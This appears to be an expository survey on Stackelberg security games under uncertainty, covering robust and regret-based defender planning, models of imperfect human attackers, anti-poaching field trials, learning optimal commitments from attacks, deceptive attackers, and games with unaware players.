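The worst-case rule always puts the guard at target 1, although a guard there hardly helps. If the attacker then strikes target 2, the defender gets −6 when it could have had 5, a regret of 11. Under the regret plan, regret never exceeds 6.2. The plan's guaranteed payoff is only slightly lower, at −6.66 instead of −6, and the defender gets −1.16 instead of −6 if the attacker strikes target 2.

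In the two-site game with a range of 1 to 3, both rules choose 4/7. The greatest regret, 0.23, occurs if site 2 is worth only 1. The rules differ when the range is wide. If site 2 could be worth anything from 1 to 20, the worst-case rule chooses the maximin plan, c = 1/6, which loses 0.83 whatever the value. Minimax regret chooses c = 0.26, which loses 0.74 if the value is below about 11.6 and 1.29 if it is higher. An owner who could not survive a large loss might reasonably prefer the maximin plan.

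Adding a plan can also change which existing plan minimax regret picks, even when it doesn't pick the new one. If the first table also had a plan C that lost 10 against the first kind of attacker and 0 against the second, neither rule would pick C. But plan B's greatest regret would rise to 6, because C would have lost nothing against the second kind, and the regret rule would switch from B to A. The worst-case rule would still pick A.

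Minimax regret is also harder to compute. MIRAGE, an algorithm by Nguyen and her co-authors, keeps a list of test cases, each with one possible set of attacker payoffs. It finds the best plan for the list, searches all permitted payoffs for the case where that plan's regret is highest, adds that case to the list and repeats. With 20 targets, it came within 5 per cent of the optimum after nine rounds. With 50 targets, it took about ten minutes.

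### Which payoff to learn next

A defender can often narrow a range by asking an expert, but each question takes time or money. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues use regret to choose the question. They ask the expert whether the attacker's payoffs at one target lie above or below the middle of their ranges, and the answer halves those ranges.

The owner of the two sites might ask whether site 2 is worth more than 2 to a thief. If the answer is no, the range narrows to between 1 and 2, the best coverage rises to 2/3 and the guaranteed loss falls from 0.43 to 0.33. If yes, the plan stays the same, but its greatest regret falls from 0.23 to 0.10. The answer can therefore reduce the guaranteed loss by at most 0.10, so the owner shouldn't pay more than 0.10 per attack to learn it.

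The most thorough way to choose a question is to calculate how much each one would reduce the greatest regret, averaged over the possible answers. This worked best in games with five targets but was about 20 times slower than the alternatives, and it was impractical with 20 targets. A quicker method is to assume that the answer will rule out the payoffs responsible for the current greatest regret. With 20 targets, this optimistic method reduced regret significantly faster than asking at random and took 8 per cent longer.

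### Several kinds of uncertainty at once

Before 2014, researchers wrote separate algorithms for errors about the attacker's payoffs, the coverage and the attacker's reasoning. *Stop the Compartmentalization* (Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe, 2014) put them into one framework.

Suppose that site 2 is worth between 1 and 3, that the guard's actual coverage may differ from the plan by up to 0.02, and that the thief may misjudge the actual coverage by a further 0.03. The thief might believe that c is 0.05 higher than planned, so the owner has to aim for just under 4/7 − 0.05, or about 0.52. The actual coverage could then be as low as 0.50, which raises the guaranteed loss from 0.43 to 0.50.

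Poor reasoning by the thief can raise the owner's worst-case loss much more. The framework allows for "monotonic" attackers, who may choose at random but are never less likely to strike a better target than a worse one. In the two-site game, such a thief might choose each site with equal probability even when site 1 is clearly better. The expected loss is then 0.5 + 2c, and the best guarantee is 5/6 at c = 1/6. An owner who knows nothing about thieves can guarantee the same, so knowing the payoffs no longer helps.

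The general algorithm, URAC, divides the defender's plans into regions where the attacker's possible responses are the same for every plan, which makes the best plan in each region easier to find. In games with six targets and small amounts of all three kinds of uncertainty, URAC's plans had an average worst-case payoff of 0.19. The interval algorithm scored −0.06, a method for errors in execution and observation scored −0.26, and a method for monotonic attackers scored −0.97. URAC was bound to do well because it optimizes the same worst case that the test measured, but the differences suggest that planning for one kind of uncertainty gives little protection against the others.

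URAC took 85 seconds to solve a game with just nine targets. If the attacker reasons perfectly, a faster method called ORAC can be used. ORAC extends the binary search by adding a margin for error to each coverage formula. It solved games with 320 targets in about 0.05 seconds when the uncertainty was about execution and observation.

### Attackers who choose a nearly best target

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* does not model why an attacker might depart from the defender's prediction. In a δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker may choose any action whose expected payoff is less than δ below its best, and the defender plans for the one that would harm the defender most. The definition excludes actions exactly δ worse because otherwise some games would have no best plan for the defender.

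If the owner estimates the thief's payoffs as 4 and 2, site 1 has to be better for the thief by δ, so 4(1 − c) − 2c = δ. The best coverage is c = (4 − δ)/6, and the expected loss is (2 + δ)/6. Setting δ = 0 gives the usual plan, c = 2/3. Setting δ = 4/7 gives the interval plan, c = 4/7, because at that coverage a thief who values site 2 at 3 instead of 2 appears, under the owner's estimates, to make a mistake of 4/7. Setting δ = 3 gives the maximin plan.

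The leader's payoff lies between the ordinary Stackelberg payoff and the maximin value, and never rises as δ, the allowance for error, grows. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and δ is below Δ, the robust plan lowers the leader's payoff by at most δ/Δ. Here Δ is the largest margin by which the leader can make any chosen action the follower's best.

For games in general, even a close approximation to the robust plan is NP-hard to find. The standard plans are not safe substitutes, because in some games the ordinary Stackelberg plan and the maximin plan both fall short of the robust plan by at least a quarter of the payoff range. Bulinski and colleagues recommend robust methods whenever the best commitment is mixed, but warn that these methods don't scale. Security games with interchangeable guards are an exception, because the interval algorithm can handle an allowance of δ by giving every payoff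 a range of the same width.

### Longer games and several defenders

In many attacks, the two sides move more than once. For example, an intruder may enter a building, see a camera and decide whether to go on. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, model such cases as a tree of moves with an interval for the follower's payoff at each end point. The leader commits to a plan for the whole tree, and the follower chooses its best response given its true payoffs. The integer program that finds the best plan is about the same size as the one for known payoffs. It also covers followers who look only a few moves ahead and judge the resulting positions by a rule the leader knows only roughly.

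Kroer and his co-authors considered requiring a single follower response to be optimal under all permitted payoffs, but such a response does not always exist. For example, at c = 0.6 in the two-site game, a thief who values site 2 at 1 goes to site 1, while one who values it at 3 goes to site 2.

Worst-case planning has a deeper problem when there are several defenders, because each may end up preparing for a different attacker. If the shop and the records office had different owners, an attack on the records would be the worst case for one and harmless to the other. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) raise this problem in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*. They instead assume that the attacker chooses its target at random, with little chance of striking one that is clearly worse for it than its best option. The attack probabilities then change smoothly with the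 payoffs, and the defenders always have an approximate equilibrium that still holds when the payoffs are slightly wrong.

A leader can face a similar difficulty when it has several followers, because they may settle on any of several equilibria. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026), the leader assumes that the followers will choose the equilibrium that is worst for the leader.

### How much caution, and whose bounds

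Whether worst-case plans are too cautious depends mainly on how wide the ranges are. In the example with three targets, the defender knew almost nothing about the attacker, but in the two-site game, a range of 1 to 3 left the owner only 0.10 worse off than a known value of 2. In *A Unifying Methodology for Confronting Uncertainties in Security Games*, Nguyen suggests choosing between robust and probabilistic methods based on the available data.

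There are also compromises between the two. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies players who know the probabilities but dislike risk. One of the measures he uses replaces the average loss by

(1/θ) log E[exp(θ × loss)],

where E is the average over possible outcomes and θ sets the degree of caution. A θ near 0 gives the average, and a very large θ gives the worst case. If the two kinds of attacker in the regret example are equally likely, plan B is better than plan A for θ below about 0.68, and worse above that.

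Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, instead plan for a slightly random attacker, who chooses each target with a probability proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff). A higher λ means fewer mistakes. This attacker splits evenly between tied targets, so at c = 2/3 the owner of the two sites would lose 1.83 on average instead of the predicted 0.33. Planning for λ = 5 gives a coverage of about 0.53 and a loss of 0.51. In simulations of decoys on two computer networks, such plans gave the defender 46 to 175 per cent more than ordinary Stackelberg plans, even when the defender had misjudged λ, but unlike an interval plan they come with no guarantee.

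That guarantee depends on the bounds being correct, and the bounds come from the same security experts as the point estimates. Kiekintveld and Kreinovich note that these experts find attackers' payoffs particularly hard to state. The table shows what happens in the two-site game if the true value of site 2 is slightly above the expert's upper bound.

| Upper bound on site 2's value | Coverage of site 1 | Guaranteed loss | Loss if the true value is just above the bound |
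|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

A higher bound raises the guaranteed loss but makes a mistake in the bound less harmful. At 20, the plan is the maximin plan and a mistake no longer matters. To choose the bound, the owner needs some idea of how likely the higher values are, even though the interval model was meant to avoid such probabilities.

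## Inferring the attacker from its past attacks

A defender can infer what an attacker wants from its past attacks, but only with a model of how the attacker chooses. Suppose the owner of the two sites keeps c at 0.66 and a fifth of attacks still target site 2, which a thief who values the sites at 4 and 2 should never attack. Some thieves may value the records more than the owner thought, or some may choose badly.

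### Attackers who choose imperfectly

The usual model of imperfect choice is quantal response, which Rahman and colleagues used for their slightly random attacker. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, write the probability of an attack on target i as

q_i = exp(λU_i) / Σ_k exp(λU_k),

where U_i is the attacker's expected payoff at target i. If λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows its choice approaches a best response. Mistakes that cost the attacker a lot are rarer than mistakes that cost it little.

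At c = 0.5, an ordinary thief expects 2 from site 1 and 1 from site 2. If λ is 0.75, the thief chooses site 1 with probability exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + exp(0.75)), or about 68 per cent. An owner who has seen 68 of 100 attacks target site 1 can estimate λ as ln(68/32), about 0.75. But thieves who value site 2 at 3 and have a λ of 1.5 would choose site 1 just as often. The owner needs to observe attacks at more than one level of coverage to tell the two types of thief apart.

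The best plan depends heavily on λ. The table assumes that the thief values the sites at 4 and 2.

| λ | Best coverage of site 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Infinite | 0.67 | 0.33 |

At λ = 0.75, knowing the exact values of λ and the thief's payoffs would barely reduce the loss, because the maximin plan already limits it to 0.83. The ordinary Stackelberg plan, c = 2/3, loses 1.83 at every finite λ.

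Yang and colleagues tested such models with an online game called The Guards and the Treasure, based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Three guards protect eight gates. The player sees the reward and penalty at each gate and the probability that a guard is there, and picks one gate to open. Plans based on quantal response did significantly better against these players than COBRA, the best earlier method. COBRA is designed for an attacker who may make any choice within a fixed distance of the best one.

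### MATCH and the weighted-features model

Unlike the quantal response plan, the MATCH algorithm doesn't need an estimate of λ. Pita, John and colleagues (2012) proposed it in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. It limits how much the defender can lose from an attacker's mistake to β times what the attacker loses from it. In the two-site game, a thief who goes to site 2 instead of site 1 gives up 4 − 6c, and the owner loses an extra 6c − 1. With β = 1, the limit is reached where these amounts are equal, at c = 5/12, or about 0.42. Setting β to 0 gives the maximin plan, and a very large β gives the Stackelberg plan.

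Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal response plan in 104 versions of the eight-gate game. The 363 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played 8,823 games in total. Four versions came from earlier work. The researchers chose the other 100 from 1,000 random ones, ranging from games in which the two plans were nearly the same to games in which they were very different. Players earned or lost 15 cents per point in a sample of their games, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed to choose a gate that was obviously best.

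MATCH did significantly better in 44 versions and significantly worse in 6, with no significant difference in the other 54. In 83 of the 100 new versions, the players' choices did not fit the quantal response model. Re-estimating λ separately for 15 versions that MATCH had won gave values from 0.01 to 1.39, and MATCH still won 8 of the 15 and lost none. Since λ varied so much with the payoffs, a defender probably can't estimate it at one site and use it at another.

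Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that the trouble lay in the expected payoffs, which few people actually calculate. They kept the quantal response formula but replaced λU_i with a weighted sum of what the player sees:

w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty.

The weights estimated from ten games played by 33 people were −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. Adding ten percentage points of coverage to a target therefore deterred a player as much as cutting its reward by 2.7 points. The model fitted the choices in 51 of the 100 versions from the MATCH experiment, while ordinary quantal response with a λ of 0.76 fitted 8.

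The difference matters in the two-site game. At c = 2/3, the thief's expected payoff is 4/3 at either site, but a thief with these weights would go to site 2 about 93 per cent of the time, because it is guarded half as often. The owner's best coverage against such a thief is about 0.37.

Nguyen and colleagues then ran their own experiments, with 547 people and 11,102 games. The table includes the earlier result for the 100 new versions and counts only statistically significant wins.

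| Plans compared | Players and gates | First plan won | No significant difference | Second plan won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH and quantal response | online, 8 | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| Weighted features and MATCH | online, 8 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Weighted features and MATCH | security experts, 8 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Weighted features and MATCH | online, 24 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| The same, with re-estimated weights | online, 24 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
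| Weighted features and improved MATCH | online, 8 | 5 | 14 | 3 |

Most of the advantage disappears against the improved MATCH (last row), which uses the same weights and a β tuned with the new model. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from knowing what players pay attention to, and a robust method can use that knowledge too.

The experts had served in an Israeli military intelligence unit. They were somewhat better at maximizing than the online players, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but still far from perfect. The weighted-features plan did better than DOBSS, which assumes a perfect attacker, in all 22 versions the experts played.

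All these players saw their payoffs on the screen, and the researchers used the same numbers to calculate the plans. The experiments are good evidence about how people choose when the defender knows their payoffs, but they don't cover cases where the defender doesn't know them.

### Evidence from wildlife parks

Poachers provide a harder test because their payoffs are unknown. They also leave far more records than terrorists do. In *Making the most of Our Regrets*, Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues compared 13 models using 2,352 poaching attacks recorded in 2012 in Queen Elizabeth National Park, Uganda, which they divided into 2,423 cells of one square kilometre. Three of the models, quantal response and two versions of the weighted-features model, had to be fitted to data, so the researchers used four fifths of the attacks for fitting and the rest for testing. They scored these three by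 AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen attacked cell above a randomly chosen cell without an attack. Guessing scores 0.5.

Quantal response and the weighted-features model both scored 0.67, while a model of perfectly rational poachers did extremely badly. The weighted-features model reached 0.73 only when the researchers added the distance from the nearest likely entry point, which matters to a person on foot. Its advantage in the laboratory thus didn't carry over until the model included that distance. Since the researchers split one year's attacks at random, the test shows how well the models fill gaps in a record, which is easier than forecasting the next year.

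Nguyen and colleagues used the model in ARROW, an algorithm that applies minimax regret when payoffs lie within ranges and poachers choose targets by weighing their features. ARROW treats the park's loss as equal to the poacher's gain, so it can estimate both from animal density. *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (2024) makes a similar assumption to plan patrols by rangers and villagers in a tiger habitat in northeast China. The assumption is convenient but may be wrong, since a poacher may want ivory or bushmeat while park managers most want to save a rare species.

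On ten random samples of 50 cells, ARROW's patrols had much lower maximum regret than the rangers' actual patrols. No rangers walked ARROW's patrols in the field. The researchers calculated the regret from the same model that ARROW uses to minimize it, so the comparison strongly favored ARROW.

Rangers tested predictions from a related project, PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security). *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes two early trials in Queen Elizabeth park. In the first, rangers searched two rarely patrolled areas that the model had marked as hotspots, and found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91 per cent of earlier months. In the second, which covered 27 areas over eight months, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in areas marked as high threat as in those marked as low threat.

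Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, point out that the one-month trial had no control group and that only 9 per cent of the areas in the longer trial were high-risk. They also note that a snare proves a poacher was there, but finding nothing proves little if the rangers barely searched. To account for this, they train several models, each using every record of a find but only the empty records from cells with at least a certain amount of patrolling.

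They then ran larger trials at Murchison Falls in Uganda and Srepok in Cambodia, in places that rangers had seldom patrolled. The rangers didn't know which risk group each place belonged to. The table shows the number of searched cells where they found signs of poaching.

| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
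| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |

In a later trial at Srepok, rangers found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells and 2 of 25 medium-risk ones.

The results at Srepok are the most convincing because rangers covered similar distances in each risk group. At Murchison Falls, they walked much further per cell in high-risk areas, perhaps because their own experience also led them to expect poaching there. In the 2017 trial, they found poaching in 8 cells per 100 kilometres walked in high-risk areas and 16 in low-risk areas, the reverse of the ranking per cell. In the 2018 trial, they found poaching at a higher rate in high-risk areas on both measures.

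Rangers at Srepok also removed over 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with 200 or 300 in a normal month. Xu and colleagues warn against such comparisons with the past because much else changes in a park. For example, Srepok had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016.

These trials show that past attacks can predict where poachers will set snares next. They don't test the game-theoretic part of PAWS, which plans patrols by assuming that poachers will respond to them. Xu and colleagues report that allowing for uncertainty in the predictions increases detection by 30 per cent on average, but this figure also comes from the model's predictions. It is still not known whether poachers would move to the low-risk areas once rangers stopped going there.

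### How each attack narrows the payoffs

Other researchers assume that the attacker does respond optimally, and study how fast a defender can find the best commitment by trying different ones. Suppose the owner knows that site 1 is worth 4 to a thief and that site 2 is worth v, which is between 1 and 3. A thief who strikes site 1 at coverage c reveals that 4(1 − c) is at least vc, so v is at most 4(1 − c)/c. A thief who strikes site 2 reveals that v is at least that much.

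The coverage at which the thief switches sites lies between 4/7 and 4/5. The owner can search for it by trying the midpoint of the remaining interval each time. If v is really 2, the search goes as follows.

| Attack | Coverage tried | Site attacked | What v can still be | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.686 | 2 | 1.83 to 3 | 3.43 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 1 | 1.83 to 2.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 1 | 1.83 to 2.09 | 0.34 |
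| 4 | 0.671 | 2 | 1.96 to 2.09 | 3.36 |

After four attacks, the owner knows v to within about 0.13 and can safely use a coverage of 0.657. Over those four attacks, the owner loses 7.5 on average, compared with 1.7 under the interval plan, c = 4/7. The new plan reduces the loss per attack by about 0.09 relative to the interval plan, so it takes another 68 attacks to make up for the extra loss from the search.

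With more targets, the possible plans form a space with many dimensions, divided by flat boundaries into regions where the attacker prefers a particular target. A defender who knows the boundaries can find the best plan in each region with a linear program, as when the payoffs are known.

Letchford and colleagues gave the first general method for finding the boundaries. The leader tries random plans until it has seen every response at least once. It then picks a plan that could still belong to either of two regions, observes the response, and searches along a line from there to a plan with a different response, halving the line each time until it hits a boundary. A few more searches nearby fix the boundary's direction. With high probability, the number of observations is of the order of

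Fk log k + dk²L,

where d is the number of the leader's actions, k the number of the follower's, and L the number of binary digits needed to write the solution exactly. F is 1/ε, where ε is the share of the space that the smallest region under consideration takes up. Random trials take a long time to hit a small region, and the method may miss regions smaller than ε altogether.

For security games, the trouble is d, which counts every possible assignment of guards and can run into the trillions. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (2014), searched the space of coverage probabilities instead, which has only one dimension per target. With n targets, their algorithm comes within ε of the best payoff with probability 1 − δ after a number of attacks of the order of

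n^6.5 (log(n/(εδ)) + L).

Here ε is the permitted error in the payoff, and L measures the precision of the payoffs. The result requires that if any plan would make the attacker choose a given target, some plan does so with a small margin. Without this condition, the best plan might work only at one exact set of coverages, which no search is guaranteed to find.

Later algorithms need far fewer attacks. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reduced the number to the order of n³L, and *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) reduced it to n²L, or roughly nL for an approximate solution. For ten targets and payoffs in hundredths, L is about 100. Ignoring constant factors, the bounds are then over 300 million attacks for Blum and colleagues, 100,000 for Peng and colleagues, and 10,000 or 1,000 for Haghtalab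 and colleagues. These are worst-case figures, but even the lowest is more practical for a customs service than for an airport guarding against bombs.

*The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) addresses the general problem. Its algorithm draws random plans only from outside the regions it has already found. It then works out one region at a time, starting from an estimate that is too large and testing points near its corners to see whether the follower's response changes.

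Given the laboratory results, it is a strong assumption that attackers respond optimally to the true coverage. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore allow responses that are only approximately optimal. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) covers followers who can't see the leader's strategy and respond instead to forecasts of it that are right on average.

### A changing sequence of attackers

The search for boundaries also assumes that the attacker's payoffs stay the same. If a different thief comes each day, the owner may see attacks that no single v can explain. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender who knows the possible types of attacker but not which will come next. The types may arrive in any order, with no fixed probabilities.

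They measure success by regret, which here means how far the defender falls short of the best single plan for the whole sequence. The comparison takes into account that each attacker would have responded differently to that plan, so it is more demanding than the one used by Müller and colleagues, which held the attacker's moves fixed.

Only finitely many plans are worth considering, because the best ones lie at or near the corners of the regions in which every type's response stays the same. If the owner expects only ordinary and commissioned thieves, who value site 2 at 2 and 3, the choice is between c = 2/3 and c = 4/7. A standard learning algorithm can then shift weight towards whichever plan would have done better so far. With n targets, k types, T attacks and payoffs between 0 and 1, the average regret per attack is of the order of

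√(n²k log(nk) / T),

according to *Learning in Auctions* (2015), which also gives a faster algorithm with an average regret of at most 2√(k/T). That algorithm must be able to call on a program that finds the best commitment for any given mix of types. With ten targets and four types, the earlier bound falls below 0.1 after about 150,000 attacks (ignoring constants) and the later one after 1,600.

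In *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026), the defender adds random noise to its record of past attackers each day, then uses the program DOBSS to find the best plan for the noisy record. Without the noise, the defender would always prepare for the most common attackers so far, and an adversary could exploit that.

Other recent work extends the setting. *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (2024) lets players use information that changes between rounds, such as the weather. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) allows several simultaneous attackers and a number of attacks that changes over time. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) shows that learning can still be feasible with many followers. Ten followers with three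 possible types each have 59,049 combinations of types, but if the types are independent and the leader sees them after each round, total regret over T rounds grows at most with the square root of 30T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

All the bounds for changing attackers so far depend on a list of types whose payoffs the defender knows. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*. Each follower's type comes from an unknown distribution, and the leader starts without knowing any type's payoffs. They proved that if the leader sees only the follower's action, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero. If the leader also learns the follower's type after each round, total regret can grow as slowly as about √T. For the owner of the two sites, learning the type would mean catching every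 thief and finding out what the records were worth to each.

### Attackers who mislead the learner

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning may choose its attacks to mislead the defender. Letchford and colleagues ruled this out by assuming either that each round brings a new attacker or that the attacker ignores the future. Neither assumption fits a burglar who plans to return and so has reason to consider the future.

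Suppose a thief values site 2 at 2 but always acts as if it were worth 3. The owner's search then leads to c = 4/7 instead of 2/3. At that coverage, a thief who really valued site 2 at 3 would strike site 1 under the usual tie-breaking rule, so the deceptive thief can do the same without revealing its true values. Its expected gain rises from 4/3 to 12/7. It loses little by pretending: when the owner tries a coverage of 0.629, the thief has to strike site 2 for 1.26 instead of site 1 for 1.49, but a single later attack under the new plan more than recovers the difference.

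Researchers call this imitative deception, because the attacker behaves throughout like some other type. The thief can gain more by imitating someone greedier.

| Value of site 2 that the thief imitates | Owner's coverage of site 1 | Thief's true expected gain | Owner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the truth) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.71 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
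| 20 | 0.17 | 3.33 | 0.83 |

If the thief imitates a value of 20, the owner chooses the maximin plan. Imitating a higher value would not help the thief, because the owner would then let the thief attack site 2. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) found that this is the normal outcome in security games. The defender then gains nothing by learning from a deceptive attacker, because it could have calculated the maximin plan without observing any attacks. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) showed that in Stackelberg games more generally, the follower can always compute optimal or near-optimal payoffs to imitate.

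One counter-measure is for the defender to commit in advance to a rule for how its plan will depend on what it learns, chosen so that attackers gain less by lying. The owner might announce a coverage of 2/3 for thieves who seem ordinary and slightly more than 4/7 for those who seem commissioned. At just over 4/7, a commissioned thief strikes site 2, so an ordinary thief pretending to be commissioned would have to strike it too. He would gain only 1.14, compared with 1.33 if he acted honestly.

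The rule removes the temptation by accepting a loss of 2.86 whenever the thief really is commissioned. It therefore beats always using c = 4/7 only if fewer than about 4 per cent of thieves are commissioned. An owner who never tries to learn should switch from 2/3 to 4/7 at about 3 per cent, so learning with protection against lies helps very little in this game. The benefit can be larger with more types and targets, and *Manipulating a Learning Defender* reports significant improvements over ignoring the deception.

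Haghtalab and colleagues instead make the defender slow to react. A lie lowers the attacker's payoff now and raises it only after the defender acts on it, so an impatient attacker will lie less if the defender waits longer. Suppose the thief values each later attack 10 per cent less than the one before. Lying at a coverage of 0.629 loses the thief 0.23 now and could gain an extra 0.38 on every attack after the owner adjusts. If the owner waits 27 attacks before using the answer, those later gains are worth less to the thief than the 0.23 lost.

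Close to the boundary, the attacker loses almost nothing by lying, and no reasonable delay prevents it, so Haghtalab and colleagues need a method that tolerates slightly wrong answers. The delay also has to grow with the attacker's patience. Against an intelligence service that plans years ahead, the required delay might be longer than the remaining life of the owner's records office.

### When the first attack is the one that matters

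Every method in this research learns by letting attacks happen, which Blum and colleagues consider reasonable against smugglers but questionable against terrorists. With four types of attacker, the regret bound of 2√(k/T) is at least 1 for the first 16 attacks, and the defender can lose at most 1 on each attack. An algorithm can therefore meet the bound and still suffer the worst possible loss on the first attack.

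Experimenting has no value for an owner who expects only one attack, because there would be no later attack in which to use what the owner learned. That owner can instead use c = 4/7 if they trust the range of 1 to 3, or the maximin plan if they don't.

A defender can still learn from substitute data, such as mock attacks, attacks on other sites or less serious crimes at the same site. The laboratory results suggest caution, since even the intelligence experts and the online players, none of whom risked prison or death, weighed the same information differently. Ten points of extra coverage offset 2.7 points of reward for the online players and about 2.0 for the experts.

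An attacker can also use less serious crimes as bait. A thief could strike site 1 repeatedly, as if the records were worth only 1, until the owner raised its coverage to 0.8. The owner's defense would then appear to work very well, with an expected loss of just 0.2 per attack. But when the thief went for the records, the guard would be away from them four days out of five, and the expected loss from that one attack would be 4.

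## Attacks the defender did not know were possible

Even the thief who used site 1 as bait attacked a site on the owner's list. Suppose the owner also keeps backup files in a van behind the building and has never thought of the van as a target. If a thief robs it, the thief gains 3 and the owner loses 8. The guard is never there, so an attack always succeeds.

The table shows what an ordinary thief, who values the two listed sites at 4 and 2, does under three of the plans discussed so far.

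| Basis of the owner's plan | Coverage of site 1 | Loss the owner expects at most | Thief's best expected gain at a listed site | Actual expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact payoffs | 2/3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 8 |
| A range of 1 to 3 for site 2 | 4/7 | 0.43 | 1.71 | 8 |
| Maximin | 1/6 | 0.83 | 3.33 | 0.83 |

The maximin plan avoids the van attack only by luck. It guards site 1 so poorly that this thief prefers it to the van, but a thief who valued the van at 3.5 would take the van, and the owner would lose 8. The plan based on exact payoffs is the most exposed because it minimizes the thief's best listed payoff, which makes any unlisted attack more attractive by comparison.

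A wider range for site 2's value would not have helped, because the maximin, interval and Bayesian methods all account only for attacks on the owner's list. Even a t-immune strategy protects only against deviations in the game's description. An owner who had listed the van and knew the thief's payoffs would have covered site 1, site 2 and the van with probabilities 7/13, 1/13 and 5/13, for an expected loss of 0.46. An owner who had listed the van but did not know the thief's payoffs could still have limited the loss to 3.08.

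### Games in which players know different moves

Harsanyi's treatment of unknown payoffs assumes that every player is aware of every possible move. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) drops this assumption. In its example, player A moves first and can go down or across. If A goes down, the game ends and both players get 1. If A goes across, B moves. If B then goes down, A gets 2 and B gets 3. If B goes across, A gets 0 and B gets 2.

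In one Nash equilibrium, A goes across and B goes down. But if A doesn't know that B can go down, A expects to get 0 by going across, so A goes down and both get 1. Knowing that B is rational doesn't help A, because A can't take into account a move it doesn't know exists.

Halpern and Rêgo model the situation as a set of games that includes the true game and every version that some player might take to be the true one. A generalized Nash equilibrium assigns each player a strategy for every game that player might believe is the true one. Each strategy must be a best response to the strategies the other players use in that game.

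Suppose both players know all the moves, but A thinks there is a probability p that B is unaware of "down". A expects 2(1 − p) from going across and 1 from going down. The table shows an equilibrium for each case.

| Player and what it believes | Move if p is below 1/2 | Move if p is above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, unsure what B knows | across | down |
| B, aware of all moves | down | down |
| B, unaware of "down" | across | across |
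| A, as the unaware B imagines A | down | down |

When p is above 1/2, both players get 1 instead of 2 and 3, although neither is actually unaware of anything.

Every game in which players may be unaware of some moves has a generalized Nash equilibrium. Halpern and Rêgo prove this by joining all the versions of the game that players might believe they are playing into one large ordinary game, where each pair of a person and a version is a separate player. A person who becomes aware of a new move counts as a new player because nobody can plan in advance for a discovery they don't know they might make.

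Some of these equilibria rest on implausible plans. In one, A goes down for any p because even the aware B plans to go across, though doing so would lower B's payoff by 1. The plan doesn't affect B's payoff as long as A never gives B the move. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) extends the theory to sequential equilibrium, which requires sensible choices even at points that play doesn't reach, and proves that such an equilibrium always exists.

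Other researchers have combined unawareness with probabilities. Halpern and Rêgo report that Heifetz, Meier and Schipper defined a Bayesian equilibrium for players who may be unaware of parts of the game, and that Feinberg defined a similar extension of Nash equilibrium.

These theories explain the van owner's loss but don't help the owner prevent it, because only someone who already knows the van is a target can calculate the equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each player acts optimally in the game they believe they are playing. The owner chooses c = 2/3, the best plan in the two-site game, and the thief takes the van, the best response in the three-site game.

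### Hypergames

Hypergames are an older way to model the same problem. In a hypergame, each player has its own version of the game, which may differ from the others in its players, actions or preferences. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors with one player who doesn't know that scissors exists. Because paper beats rock, paper seems unbeatable to that player, who will always choose it and lose to scissors. Hypergame theorists call such an outcome a strategic surprise.

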